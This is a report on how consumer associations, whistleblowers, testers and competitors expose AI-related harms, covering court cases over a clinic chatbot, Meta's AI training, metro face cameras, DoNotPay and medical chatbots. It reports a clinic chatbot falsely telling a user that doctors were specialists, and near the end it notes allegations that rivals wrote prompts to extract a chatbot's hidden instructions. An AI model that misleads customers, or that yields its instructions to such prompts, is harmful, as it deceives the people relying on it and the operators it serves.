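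Audits like these can uncover a pattern that no customer would notice and that the company may not have intended. A firm that prices by postcode can charge one ethnic group more without recording anyone's ethnicity. But the reporters needed websites that would quote a price for any location, and the academics needed trip records, which Chicago publishes. Nobody can test SafeRent's scoring system with an invented tenant, because the score depends on a real credit file. Even after a successful audit, lawyers still have to find a claimant who paid the higher price.

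### Leaks and whistleblowers

Some harms are apparent only to people inside a company. Lu (2025) argues in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* that users mostly could not perceive the harms of Meta's social media algorithms until whistleblowers came forward. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents, including the company's research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. A girl who felt worse after using the app could not have learned from her own experience that the company had studied the same reaction in many others.

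Leaked documents are especially useful for proving what a company knew. But they can reveal only what someone there recorded, so if a company never compared its scores by race, there is no comparison to leak. Leaks also depend on an employee willing to risk their career. Kim objects that a system that waits for insiders in effect relies "on wrongdoers to expose wrongdoing".

### What companies disclose about themselves

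On 18 April 2026 a customer of the American airline JetBlue complained on X that a fare had risen by $230 in a day while he was trying to book a trip to a funeral. A JetBlue account advised him to clear his cookies or use a private browser window, then deleted the reply. Four days later a proposed class action accused the airline of setting fares with customers' personal data. Mayer Brown's *New Class Action Targets “Surveillance Pricing”* (2026) notes that the claimant relies heavily on the exchange as an admission. JetBlue calls the reply an error and says personal data does not determine its fares.

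The JetBlue post is a good reason to investigate but weak proof, because whoever wrote it may have known no more about the airline's pricing software than the customer did. The claimant's lawyers have partly allowed for this by conceding that personalised pricing is legal in the United States and basing the case on the alleged secret collection of data.

Formal documents are more reliable, and a privacy policy was enough for one of the fastest interventions against an AI company. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot on 20 January 2025, and the app led the download charts a week later. On 28 January, the Italian consumer association Altroconsumo and its international group, Euroconsumers, complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority.

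The associations based their complaint on the policy DeepSeek had published on its website, and asked the Garante for an urgent temporary restriction (Euroconsumers, 2025). DeepSeek stored users' data in China, according to the policy, which mentioned none of the safeguards that EU law requires for such transfers. DeepSeek also said the service was not for under-18s without explaining how it checked users' ages. The associations did not need to test the chatbot or find an injured user.

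The Garante wrote to DeepSeek the same day and gave it 20 days to reply (TechRadar, *Italy launches DeepSeek investigation over privacy concerns*, 2025). DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante went further than the associations had asked and imposed an immediate "definitive limitation" on the processing of Italian users' data (D'Ottavio, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*). Belgium's authority opened an investigation that day after a complaint from another member of the group, and the Portuguese and Spanish members also filed complaints that week (Euroconsumers, *The full story of DeepSeek*, 2025).

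Euronews (2025) reported that the associations' letter had triggered the Italian inquiry. That is plausible, but the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, sent formal questions within hours and may already have been interested, since it had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. A more serious limit of relying on privacy policies is that they contain only what the company is prepared to put in writing. If DeepSeek had published a well-drafted policy and handled the data in the same way, the associations would have had little to complain about.

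Legislators can force companies to disclose more. Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Groundwork Collaborative expects the notices to help researchers choose targets, but points out that they don't show which data the company used or whether the price went up.

### How a matched test works

In principle, JetBlue's denial is easy to check with a matched test, which compares two profiles that are alike except for one trait. A tester could look up the same flight at the same moment in two browsers, one with cookies and one without, and repeat this for several hundred flights. If cookies don't affect fares, neither browser should be consistently more expensive. The Instacart experiment instead kept the basket constant and let the shoppers vary in many ways at once, so it could reveal a price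 difference but not isolate its cause.

An association that wants to know whether a hiring tool disadvantages older people could send it 500 pairs of applications, each pair identical except for the date of birth, and compare the results for the older and younger applicants.

| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both get an interview | 90 |
| Neither gets an interview | 340 |
| Only the younger applicant gets one | 60 |
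| Only the older applicant gets one | 10 |

The 430 pairs with equal results provide no evidence about the effect of age. If age made no difference, the other 70 should divide about evenly, like coin tosses. A split of 60 to 10 would almost never happen by chance. With ten pairs instead of 500, perhaps one or two would have had unequal results, too few to prove anything. Repetition also accounts for the randomness of language models, which can rate the same CV differently on different days.

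A very crude rule is far easier to expose. In 2020 the online tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected an applicant, who then applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and in 2023 iTutorGroup settled for $365,000.

Kim and Eisler think such tests make algorithms easier to hold to account than human managers, since software applies the same criteria to everyone and a tester can run it again with one detail changed. They cite an experiment in which commercial language models scored about 361,000 CVs, and the scores differed consistently by race and gender. Their argument holds for software that outsiders can use, such as a commercial language model that anyone can pay to query. But an employer's screening product accepts only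 applications for real vacancies, and the employer may combine it with other filters. An outside test can justify a lawsuit, but proving what happened to real applicants usually requires the company's own records.

### What gets in the way

Personalisation makes it hard to build two profiles that are alike. New accounts are easy to match, but a system may treat them as new customers and never show them what it shows regular customers. Real accounts have realistic histories, but these differ in hundreds of ways. Testers can create accounts and give each the same history over several weeks, though this takes much more work per pair.

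Companies may also notice the testers, because hundreds of similar accounts look like fraud. They can then close the accounts for breaking the terms of use. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. Testers in the United States have less reason to fear prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that creating fictitious profiles to audit a website does not violate the federal hacking law merely because the website's terms forbid it. The company can still close the testers' accounts and might sue them for breach of contract.

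An association can test an AI system for bias by submitting synthetic profiles, but an invented applicant can't sue. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed a Black tester who never meant to rent a flat to sue a landlord who had falsely told her that none were available. Kim and Eisler want courts to extend this approach to tests with synthetic profiles. Until courts do, an association that finds bias this way may still need a real applicant to bring a claim.

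Finally, a test shows only how a system behaved that day. Developers often update models, sometimes without announcing it, and a company can change the disputed feature as soon as someone asks about it. Instacart's price tests at Target had ended by the time the company answered the researchers' questions, and since 22 December 2025 nobody has been able to repeat the experiment at any shop. The volunteers' dated screenshots are now outsiders' main evidence of what shoppers saw.

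## What have consumer associations achieved in AI cases?

Consumer associations have won AI cases over things that outsiders could see, such as a chatbot's false answers or cameras on a metro platform. They lost when they tried to stop Meta from training AI models on people's Facebook and Instagram posts.

### Three questions to a clinic's chatbot

The case against the German beauty clinic Aesthetify rested on a single chat. On 3 April 2025 a user asked the company's chatbot whether its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then which specialist title they held, and finally just whether they were specialists. The chatbot said each time that they were specialists, gave a different title in every answer and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and two of the three titles don't exist.

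The claimant was Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which has published the judgment. It had already won a separate case against Aesthetify in July 2025 over before-and-after pictures of reshaped noses and chins, according to *Vorher-Nachher-Bilder bei medizinischen Beauty-Eingriffen unzulässig* (2025), a press release from its lawyers, BRANDI. That case went up to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

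A week after the chat, the association sent Aesthetify a warning letter demanding €260 in costs and a signed promise to stop, with a penalty for any breach. The company switched the chatbot off at once and later brought it back with an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". It admitted that the answers had been wrong, but it would not sign or pay. Under German law, a company that has broken the rules once is presumed likely to do so again, and fixing the fault does not normally rebut that presumption. So the association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on every point.

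Nobody disputed the facts. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers were not the company's own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities and no human had decided what it would write. An outside contractor had built the chatbot using only texts from the clinic, none of which contained the false titles.

The judges did not need to find out where the error came from, because German unfair competition law prohibits misleading commercial conduct and a business can act through a machine. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice had treated contracts assembled by an online document generator as the provider's own acts, although no person worked on any of them. The Hamm judges applied the same reasoning to Aesthetify, which had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and could set limits on its answers. They took the quick repair in April 2025 as proof of that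 control. Correct source texts were no defence, because liability depends on what the customer was told.

The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a more lenient test of reasonable care. Patients considering cosmetic treatment obviously ask about a doctor's qualifications, so a careful clinic would have checked the chatbot's answers to such questions before switching it on. Aesthetify also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes. The judges replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's, and that the clinic was unlikely to have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. They cited no survey for the first claim, and a later defendant could contest it with evidence.

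The ruling leaves companies one possible defence. Because the questions in this case were neutral, the judges expressly did not decide whether an operator is liable for falsehoods that a user provokes with leading questions. Associations that test chatbots therefore have a good reason to ask neutral questions.

DLA Piper (2026) reads the ruling and a second case as an early sign that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a website. According to CMS, the Hamm court allowed an appeal because the question was new, and the Federal Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled yet. The main change for patients came 13 months before the judgment, when the false answers disappeared as soon as the warning letter arrived.

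### The attempt to stop Meta's AI training

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI models on public posts by adult users in the EU and on their interactions with its AI. Meta had planned to start in June 2024 but postponed after objections from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (its lead privacy regulator in the EU) and others, including Verbraucherzentrale NRW.

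The association sent a warning letter on 30 April. On 12 May it asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before a full trial. It challenged only the use of public posts. The court heard the application on 22 May and rejected it the next day, four days before the training began. heise online's *Urgent decision* quotes the association's reason for wanting a decision before the start, which was that data "can only be retrieved with difficulty" once a model has absorbed it.

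The association's evidence consisted mainly of Meta's own announcements and documents, plus some reports of users who had trouble objecting. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data. Meta had not asked for consent and relied on its "legitimate interest", which permits the use of data if the interest is genuine and lawful, the data is necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The court examined each condition in turn in its judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW also published.

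Meta easily showed a legitimate interest, because a commercial interest can qualify and Meta had described the assistant it wanted to build. On necessity, the association suggested that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with its AI. Meta answered that these would not work as well, particularly for teaching a model regional habits. The judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative.

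Meta had the burden of proving necessity, but the lower standard of proof in urgent cases worked in its favour. According to the judgment, a party in an urgent case has to show only that a fact is more likely than not, whereas a full trial requires the judges to be convinced of it. This contradicts Max Schrems, the founder of the privacy organisation noyb, who says in noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) that an interim injunction takes much more proof than an ordinary case.

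The decision on the third condition was the closest. The judges found that users could have expected AI training only for what they posted after 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. They also accepted that Meta could not easily remove data from a trained model. But the posts were already public, Meta had stripped out some identifying details, and users had about six weeks to object. People who appear in someone else's posts have no such option, but the judges decided the intrusion on them was slight. They also gave weight to the EU's declared aim of leading the world in trustworthy AI.

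The Cologne judges took a bolder approach to sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about matters such as health, with narrow exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a dataset collected as a whole falls under the ban if it contains even one sensitive item that cannot be separated from the rest. The Cologne judges accepted that Meta's dataset would certainly contain such items, but concluded, by analogy with an earlier ruling on search engines, that the ban applies to untargeted AI training only after the person concerned asks for removal. This is hard to reconcile with the text of Article 9, and the judges said a court might have to refer the question to the Court of Justice in a full trial.

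The association's other argument relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms. The Act forbids them to combine personal data from different services without consent, and Meta planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one dataset. The judges held that "combining" means deliberately linking data about the same person, as a company does when it builds a profile, and that putting partly anonymised fragments into a common dataset does not count.

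*AI hot mess*, by the law professor Pesch, a critic of the ruling, gives an account of the hearing that makes this outcome surprising. Meta cited an unpublished European Commission decision, but at first refused to show it and then supplied less than two pages. The judges suggested postponing the training by two or three months, and said that the plan would clearly breach the Digital Markets Act. By the next day they had changed their minds. Pesch also reports that the judges relied on sworn statements from a Meta product director in California that did not meet the formal requirements. Her account comes from two people who were in the room, one of them on the association's side. The official minutes of the six-hour hearing are three pages long, too short to confirm or refute her account. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, but the reversal suggests that the case was closer than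 it appears from the judgment.

### Two regulators, two positions

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) published its position the night before the hearing. It had reviewed Meta's plans and recommended changes, some of which Meta made, including a better way to object. The commission asked Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards worked, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025). Pesch objects that the commission's statement was one page long and cited no provision of the GDPR, but the judges noted that their conclusion agreed with the commission's.

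Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who supervises Meta's German office, had started his own urgent proceedings. He intended to ban Meta from training AI on German users' data for at least three months and gave it until 26 May to respond, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). But in court he agreed with Meta that AI training can be a legitimate interest and that the data were in principle necessary. He disagreed mainly about older posts, because he thought users could have expected AI training only from about 27 May 2025. He also had doubts about details such as credit card numbers and car registrations.

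The training began on 27 May, and the commissioner dropped his plan for a ban. Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order against initiating* records that he took the Cologne ruling into account and acted in agreement with the other German authorities. The association's defeat therefore helped to end the only official attempt to stop the training in Germany. The federal data protection commissioner later criticised both the Cologne judges and the Irish commission, as heise online's *Data protection officer finds Meta's AI training with user data "unbelievable"* reported, but by then Meta was already using the posts.

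### Too early to know, too late to sue

A month later, on 27 June 2025, a second organisation, the Dutch foundation SOMI, applied for an interim injunction in Schleswig-Holstein. EU rules entitle SOMI to sue in other member states. It had the same lawyers as Verbraucherzentrale NRW and knew why the Cologne judges had refused the first application.

The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) dismissed SOMI's application for an interim injunction on 12 August without deciding whether the training was lawful. Interim injunctions are for urgent cases, and German courts generally expect an application within about a month. The judges counted from 14 April, when SOMI first knew of the threatened breach from Meta's announcement. SOMI filed 74 days later and, despite several invitations to explain, gave no convincing reason for the wait.

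SOMI answered that the extent of the training had become clear only at the Cologne hearing. Its lawyers added that they still didn't know exactly how Meta was using the data. The judges replied that this might be a reason to reject the application, since a court can hardly prohibit a practice the claimant can't specify. SOMI also cited Meta's privacy policy to argue that the company was training on data from advertising partners. Meta denied this, and the judges believed Meta.

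An association bringing a preventive case has to file before some of the most useful evidence is available. Verbraucherzentrale NRW filed on 12 May, two days before a month had passed since the announcement. The Irish commission published its assessment on 21 May. According to Pesch, it emerged only at the hearing on 22 May that the posts would go into Llama, the general-purpose model behind many of Meta's AI products. Meta changed its privacy policy on 27 May. This information would have helped an association decide what to argue, but it came too late for the application. The most direct evidence of harm would have been a model that reproduced private details from people's posts, but nobody could test for this before Meta had trained the model.

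Pesch thinks the Schleswig judges were wrong to start the one-month period so early. She argues that an application against planned training and one against training already under way concern different things, so SOMI's application against the current training should not have failed because SOMI had not challenged the plans in time. The judges' rule encourages organisations to act while they can still prevent harm, but it also benefits companies that announce their plans early and in general terms, because the month starts before outsiders know the details. The judges did leave one safeguard, saying that they would have assessed the urgency differently if Meta had announced a narrower use of data than it actually made.

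The Schleswig judges also commented on Article 9, disagreeing with Cologne. They thought the training very probably broke the ban on using sensitive data where posts concerned people who had no account. Those people can look themselves up in a search engine, but they can't find out whether a training dataset includes them. This is a good answer to the Cologne analogy, since people can't ask for data to be removed if they don't know it is there. SOMI then announced that the court had found breaches of the GDPR, according to MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects block* (2025). That overstates the ruling, because the judges dismissed the case for lack of urgency and their view of Article 9 did not affect the outcome.

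### SOMI's claim for damages

A claim for damages has no one-month limit. On 23 February 2026, SOMI announced a new collective action against Meta in Germany over AI training and the "addictive design" of Meta's chatbot, as MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) reported. The action relies on the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and their content. SOMI wants compensation for users in Germany and better protection for minors and adults. No court appears to have ruled on the action yet.

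SOMI later lost a similar case on 30 April 2026, when the Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed its claim against the social network X for unlawful use of German users' data. In Germany, an association can claim damages for a group only if the individual claims are similar enough, and the judges found that these were not, according to MLex's *X sees lawsuit over GDPR breach allegations dismissed in Germany* (2026). The amount of harm, if any, differed from user to user. Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* contrasts this with a 2025 decision in Amsterdam that allowed such claims to proceed together.

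The Meta action could meet the same objection. A user who once posted a holiday photo has hardly lost the same thing as a user who wrote for years about an illness, even though both had their posts used for training. The claim about the chatbot's design looks even harder to bring as a group, because the effect of an addictive product depends on how much each person used it. SOMI's best chance may be to ask for the same modest sum for each user, to compensate for the loss of control over data that the whole group shares.

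### Cameras in the São Paulo metro

Brazilian law avoids this difficulty. Under a 1985 statute on public civil actions, an association that has existed for at least a year can sue over harm to the public as a whole. Any damages for that collective harm go into a public fund, so the judge does not have to compare individual losses.

In August 2018, the consumer institute IDEC sued ViaQuatro, the private operator of a São Paulo metro line, under the statute. That April, ViaQuatro had installed advertising screens on platform doors, with cameras that detected passengers' faces and estimated their age, gender and emotional reaction to the adverts. The company had publicised the new doors itself, so IDEC did not have to discover any of this. ViaQuatro argued in its defence that the system only produced statistics and identified nobody.

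In September 2018, within weeks of the filing, a judge ordered ViaQuatro to switch the cameras off while the case continued. In May 2021, the first-instance judge ruled that the company had no right to capture passengers' faces for commercial purposes without informing them and obtaining their consent, whether or not it identified them. IDEC had asked for R$100 million in collective damages. The judge awarded R$100,000, which an appeal court raised in 2023 to R$500,000 (about $100,000 at the time).

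The interim order mattered far more than the money because it ended the practice after about five months, before Brazil's general data protection law had come into force. Like Verbraucherzentrale NRW in Cologne, IDEC wanted a quick order against a new use of personal data. But the practice IDEC challenged was already under way in public, and ViaQuatro lost some advertising information when it stopped, whereas an order against Meta would have interrupted one of the company's main projects.

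### What the associations could prove from outside

The kind of fact in dispute accounts for much of the difference between these results.

| Case | Main dispute | Where the evidence was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetify, Hamm | Whether the clinic answers for its chatbot | On a public website; the clinic admitted the error | Injunction, open to appeal |
| ViaQuatro, São Paulo | Whether reading faces without consent is lawful | On the platforms and in the company's own publicity | Cameras off, collective damages |
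| Meta, Cologne | Whether Meta needed the posts and its safeguards were adequate | Mostly inside Meta | Application rejected |
| Meta, Schleswig | Whether the case was still urgent | With SOMI itself | Application dismissed |

In Hamm and São Paulo, the parties agreed on what the system had done and argued about the law. In Cologne, the association had to contest statements about how well Meta's engineering worked. It could suggest synthetic data as an alternative but could not train a model on it and compare the results. When Meta said that its objection form worked apart from the usual error rate, the association could answer only with individual complaints.

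Missing evidence explains only part of the defeat. Nobody in the Cologne case disputed that the dataset would contain sensitive data and posts from both platforms, yet the association still lost on Article 9 and the Digital Markets Act, which were questions of law. Judges in Schleswig interpreted Article 9 the other way on much the same facts. Associations can also win disputes about personal data, as IDEC did against ViaQuatro. The cases are too few to be sure, but the scale of what the association asked the judges to stop may matter as much as the evidence.

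Verbraucherzentrale NRW could still bring a full case against Meta. The higher standard of proof would then apply, and Meta would have to convince the judges that it needed the posts to train its AI. But the case would come too late to prevent that training, which began in May 2025.

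## When do competitors' suits expose AI harms?

In the Cologne case, Meta claimed that synthetic data would not train its models as well as people's posts. Another AI developer could have tested that claim, but none sued. Most large developers also train on text that people have put online, so a ruling against Meta would have threatened them too.

### What a rival can notice

A competitor usually knows the technology, tests competing products and loses money when customers believe false claims about them. Customers often lack the knowledge to spot those false claims. For example, someone who uses an "AI lawyer" because a human one costs too much is poorly equipped to judge the letter it drafts.

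Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal at a New York law firm, tried such a service in early 2023: DoNotPay, which its makers advertised as "The World's First Robot Lawyer". ABA Journal's *Inside the claims against DoNotPay's Joshua Browder* reports that she tried to produce three documents and received one, an undated demand letter. The letter included an interest rate that the chatbot had never asked her about and that was lower than the maximum she could have charged. An ordinary customer would probably have sent the letter without learning that they could have claimed more. Tewson was investigating in her spare time, not for a competitor, but any law firm employs people who could spot the same mistake.

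The US Supreme Court made a similar argument in a case about fruit juice. Coca-Cola sold a blend whose label prominently displayed the words "pomegranate blueberry", although those juices made up less than 1% of it, according to ABA Journal's *POM Wonderful may sue over competitor's juice label, despite FDA regulation*. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets businesses sue over false advertising. Coca-Cola replied that the Food and Drug Administration already regulated juice labels. On 12 June 2014 the justices ruled 8–0 that POM could sue, according to SCOTUSblog's *POM Wonderful LLC v. The Coca Cola Company*. They reasoned that the agency does not pursue every objectionable label and knows less about the market than companies that compete in it daily. They wrote that competitors' awareness of unfair practices may be "far more immediate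 and accurate" than that of regulators, as quoted in McDermott Will & Emery's *Competitors Can Bring Suit Against FDA-Regulated Labels*.

This was an argument about how two statutes fit together, and the justices cited no study of who notices deception first. Later events don't help the argument much, since a jury decided in 2016 that Coca-Cola's label had not misled buyers. The FTC had also found in 2013 that POM made health claims for its own juice without adequate evidence, and an appeals court largely agreed.

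### Germany: an injunction without proof of loss

Germany's Unfair Competition Act lets a business seek an injunction against a competitor's unfair conduct without proving that it lost sales. The business must sell comparable goods or services more than occasionally. The consumer association that sued over the clinic's chatbot relied on the same statute.

A rival normally begins with a warning letter, as that association did. If the recipient won't sign a promise to stop, the rival can apply for an interim injunction. The Act presumes that such cases are urgent, unless the rival has waited much longer than the usual month to apply.

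Section 3a of the Act extends this procedure to breaches of other laws. A company acts unfairly if it breaks a rule that governs market conduct in the interest of market participants and the breach can appreciably affect consumers or competitors (Fratini, 2024). German lawyers long disagreed about whether a competitor could use this section to enforce the GDPR.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 4 October 2024 that the GDPR allows national law to let competitors sue over breaches. The case, Lindenapotheke (C-21/23), concerned a pharmacy owner who sold pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon without obtaining customers' explicit consent to the use of their health data. A competing pharmacist sued and won in two German courts, according to *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, before Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the case to the EU court. The EU judges accepted that a competitor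 may sue to protect its own interests rather than anyone's privacy, as the law firm Bristows explains. They also thought injunctions won by competitors could be particularly effective, according to LexBlog, because one order can prevent many infringements. In March 2025 the Federal Court of Justice decided the case in the competitor's favour.

The ruling could matter for AI products that handle sensitive data. Suppose two companies offer chatbots that assess medical symptoms. One asks for explicit consent and loses the users who refuse, while the other stores every user's questions without consent. In Germany the first company can now seek an injunction against the second, even if no user has complained or knows what happens to the data.

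The Court permitted the German rule but did not require other member states to adopt it. However, a separate EU directive from 2005 requires every state to let competitors challenge unfair practices towards consumers, in court or before a public authority. Whether section 3a also covers the AI Act seems to be an open question. The Act's duty to tell people they are talking to a machine is a good candidate for coverage, since it protects customers while they are dealing with a business.

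### The United States: a rival must show its own injury

The Lanham Act is stricter about who can sue. The Supreme Court set the test in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014). Lexmark made printers and toner cartridges, and other companies refurbished its used cartridges with chips from Static Control. Static Control alleged that Lexmark had falsely told those companies that using the chips was illegal.

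A claimant must have a commercial interest at stake, such as sales or business reputation. It must also show that its injury flows directly from the deception, which happens when deceived customers "withhold trade from the plaintiff" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2014). The claimant doesn't have to be a direct competitor, and Static Control passed the test although it did not sell cartridges. But a consumer who buys a disappointing product because of a false advert can't sue under this Act and must rely on other laws, mostly state ones.

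The Act's false-advertising rule also covers only false claims about certain subjects. In 2026 a federal appeals court covering California held that the rule does not apply to lies about who originated a product idea, according to Adli Law Group's *9th Circuit clarifies unfair advertising law*. An AI company there could still sue a rival for exaggerating a model's accuracy, but probably not for falsely claiming to have invented the method behind it. Even when a claim qualifies, damages are hard to obtain, according to 43(B)log, a law professor's blog on advertising law, which cites an August 2025 appeal ruling in a dispute between two diagnostics companies.

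### Three cases against one "robot lawyer"

Joshua Browder started DoNotPay in 2015 as a free chatbot for contesting parking tickets. By 2023 it charged $36 for two months and offered to draft divorce settlements, defamation letters and court filings. A law firm, a customer and the FTC each brought a case against DoNotPay.

| Who brought it | Start | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MillerKing, a law firm | March 2023 | Dismissed in November 2023 | The firm showed no injury of its own |
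| Jonathan Faridian, a customer, as a proposed class action | March 2023 | Settled in June 2024 on confidential terms | Both sides chose to settle, after DoNotPay had sought private arbitration |
| FTC | September 2024, when it announced its complaint | Final order in early 2025, with $193,000 to pay | The FTC needed no injury of its own, and DoNotPay agreed to the order |

In *MillerKing LLC v. DoNotPay Inc* (2023), a firm of six lawyers sued DoNotPay on 15 March 2023 on behalf of itself and every other law firm in the United States. MillerKing argued that DoNotPay misled customers by calling itself a lawyer when it had no licence. Chief Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the US District Court for the Southern District of Illinois dismissed the case on 17 November without deciding whether that was true. She based her decision on a question borrowed from the late Justice Scalia, "What's it to you?",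 meaning whether MillerKing had a personal stake in the dispute.

MillerKing had not named a client who had left, considered leaving or even heard of DoNotPay. People who used the service to fight a parking ticket might never have hired a lawyer. The firm cited *Lexmark*, but the judge noted that Static Control had described false statements made to its own customers, whereas MillerKing made only general allegations. She also declined to infer a loss from DoNotPay's rapid growth. She did not accept that the two were direct competitors, because MillerKing employed lawyers who appeared in court and DoNotPay generated documents online.

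In court, DoNotPay's lawyers listed the things a law firm does that DoNotPay could not do. This argument helped the company here but was awkward for its advertising. DoNotPay's chief executive had publicly described a goal "to replace the $200-billion-dollar legal industry with artificial intelligence", according to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*.

The judge had good reason to demand evidence of a loss, but that is hard to provide when an AI service is much cheaper than the profession it imitates, because many of its customers would otherwise have bought nothing. A company that sells nearly the same product has a better chance of showing a loss. In January 2026 a Californian court found that ChowNow, which provides online platforms for restaurants, had alleged a sufficient injury from a direct rival's advertising, as Bloomberg Law's *ChowNow's False Advertising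 Claims Against Rival Move Forward* (2026) reports.

Faridian had no such difficulty, because he had paid for documents and said that some were too badly drafted to use. But DoNotPay, which sold a tool that warned people about arbitration clauses, asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration under its customer contract. Another customer had sued, saying that cancelling a subscription was "nearly impossible". A different judge sent that case to arbitration in July 2023, but the customer had not begun arbitration by August. Faridian's case settled in principle in June 2024, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' DoNotPay reaches settlement in suit*, and JD Journal (2024) reported that the terms were confidential. Other subscribers learned nothing from the settlement about the quality of their own documents.

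The FTC's complaint contained details that neither private case had made public. It alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer, had hired no lawyers to check the documents, and used technology that had not been trained on a comprehensive and current body of law. An assault victim who wanted to sue could enter only a short phrase about the incident, and then received a half-page letter. The FTC's final order required DoNotPay to notify everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The $193,000 it paid came to less than a dollar for each of the about 250,000 subscribers it had in mid-2021, by MillerKing's account.

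The suit by MillerKing, a law firm, made detailed allegations public 18 months before the FTC did. But California's State Bar, which regulates lawyers there, had already opened an investigation in November 2021. Browder promised the State Bar in January 2022 that he would drop the "robot lawyer" slogan, but it was still in the app stores in November 2023. The FTC had saved its first copies of the website on 13 March 2023, two days before MillerKing sued. MillerKing's complaint also made little use of the special knowledge that the Supreme Court credits to competitors. It relied heavily on DoNotPay's advertising, Browder's announcements and bad reviews from customers, all of which anybody could read.

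### Two medical chatbots

Few competitor suits from 2025 and 2026 seem to concern what an AI product does rather than who copied whose technology. One of the clearest exceptions is the dispute between Doximity and OpenEvidence, whose chatbots answer doctors' medical questions. OpenEvidence sued first, in June 2025, over alleged theft of trade secrets. Doximity responded with a suit accusing OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims, according to Van Alstin in *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other in spat over medical AI*.

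Patients had an interest in whether that accusation was true, because a doctor who overestimates a chatbot may check its answers less carefully, and the patient will never have seen the advertising. But the companies settled both sides' claims, so no trial tested them (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, October 2026).

Doctors learned more about the products from researchers. In July 2026 a group that included Stanford and Harvard academics published NOHARM, a benchmark that tested several AI systems on 1,100 real clinical cases. Physicians contributed about 13,000 annotations on possible harm to patients, Fortune (2026) reported. Doximity's tool ranked first. OpenEvidence's chief executive disputed the score, suggesting that Doximity had been given a second attempt and that its system could remember the first. Rivals are good at finding this sort of flaw in a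 test, and OpenEvidence raised its objection, correct or not, without a lawsuit.

### Which harms rivals leave alone

Companies have little reason to sue each other over a practice they share, such as training on public posts. A hiring-software company that has never tested its own product for age bias would be foolish to sue a competitor over age bias, because the competitor could demand its records.

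Even an honest company may lose nothing from a competitor's harmful product. Landlords buy tenant scores, but SafeRent's alleged discrimination was against renters. If the score predicts missed rent well enough for landlords, they have no reason to switch to a fairer competitor, so that competitor cannot show lost sales. Similarly, employers choose hiring software, but applicants are harmed by its mistakes. A rival could sue for false advertising if the seller falsely told employers that the software was free of bias, but not if the seller had said nothing about bias.

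Competitors' suits are therefore most useful when the victim is also the buyer, or when the seller has made a specific false promise. The two medical chatbots fit the second description, so the lack of a ruling is more frustrating.

Rivals can also end a case without telling the public what they found. A judge has to approve the settlement of an American class action, which is how the SafeRent terms became public. A settlement between two companies usually needs no such approval. OpenEvidence also settled with another competitor, Veracity Health, in late 2025, and Bloomberg Law could not immediately obtain the terms (*OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). In Germany, a signed promise can end a dispute before it reaches court. That may protect customers from then on, but those who have already relied on a false answer won't learn that it was false.

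### Lawsuits as a way to obstruct

OpenEvidence sued three competitors in 2025. After Doximity bought one of them, Pathway Medical, OpenEvidence dropped that case and said it would pursue the allegations in its suit against Doximity instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Law360 reported Doximity's complaint that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition". As a defendant, Doximity had an interest in making that complaint, and none of the three cases reached a trial that could have tested it.

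Among other things, OpenEvidence accused rivals of using other people's credentials to question its chatbot and of writing prompts designed to extract its hidden instructions. If true, this goes well beyond ordinary testing. But companies may hesitate to test a competitor's product at all if the competitor can sue them over the test.

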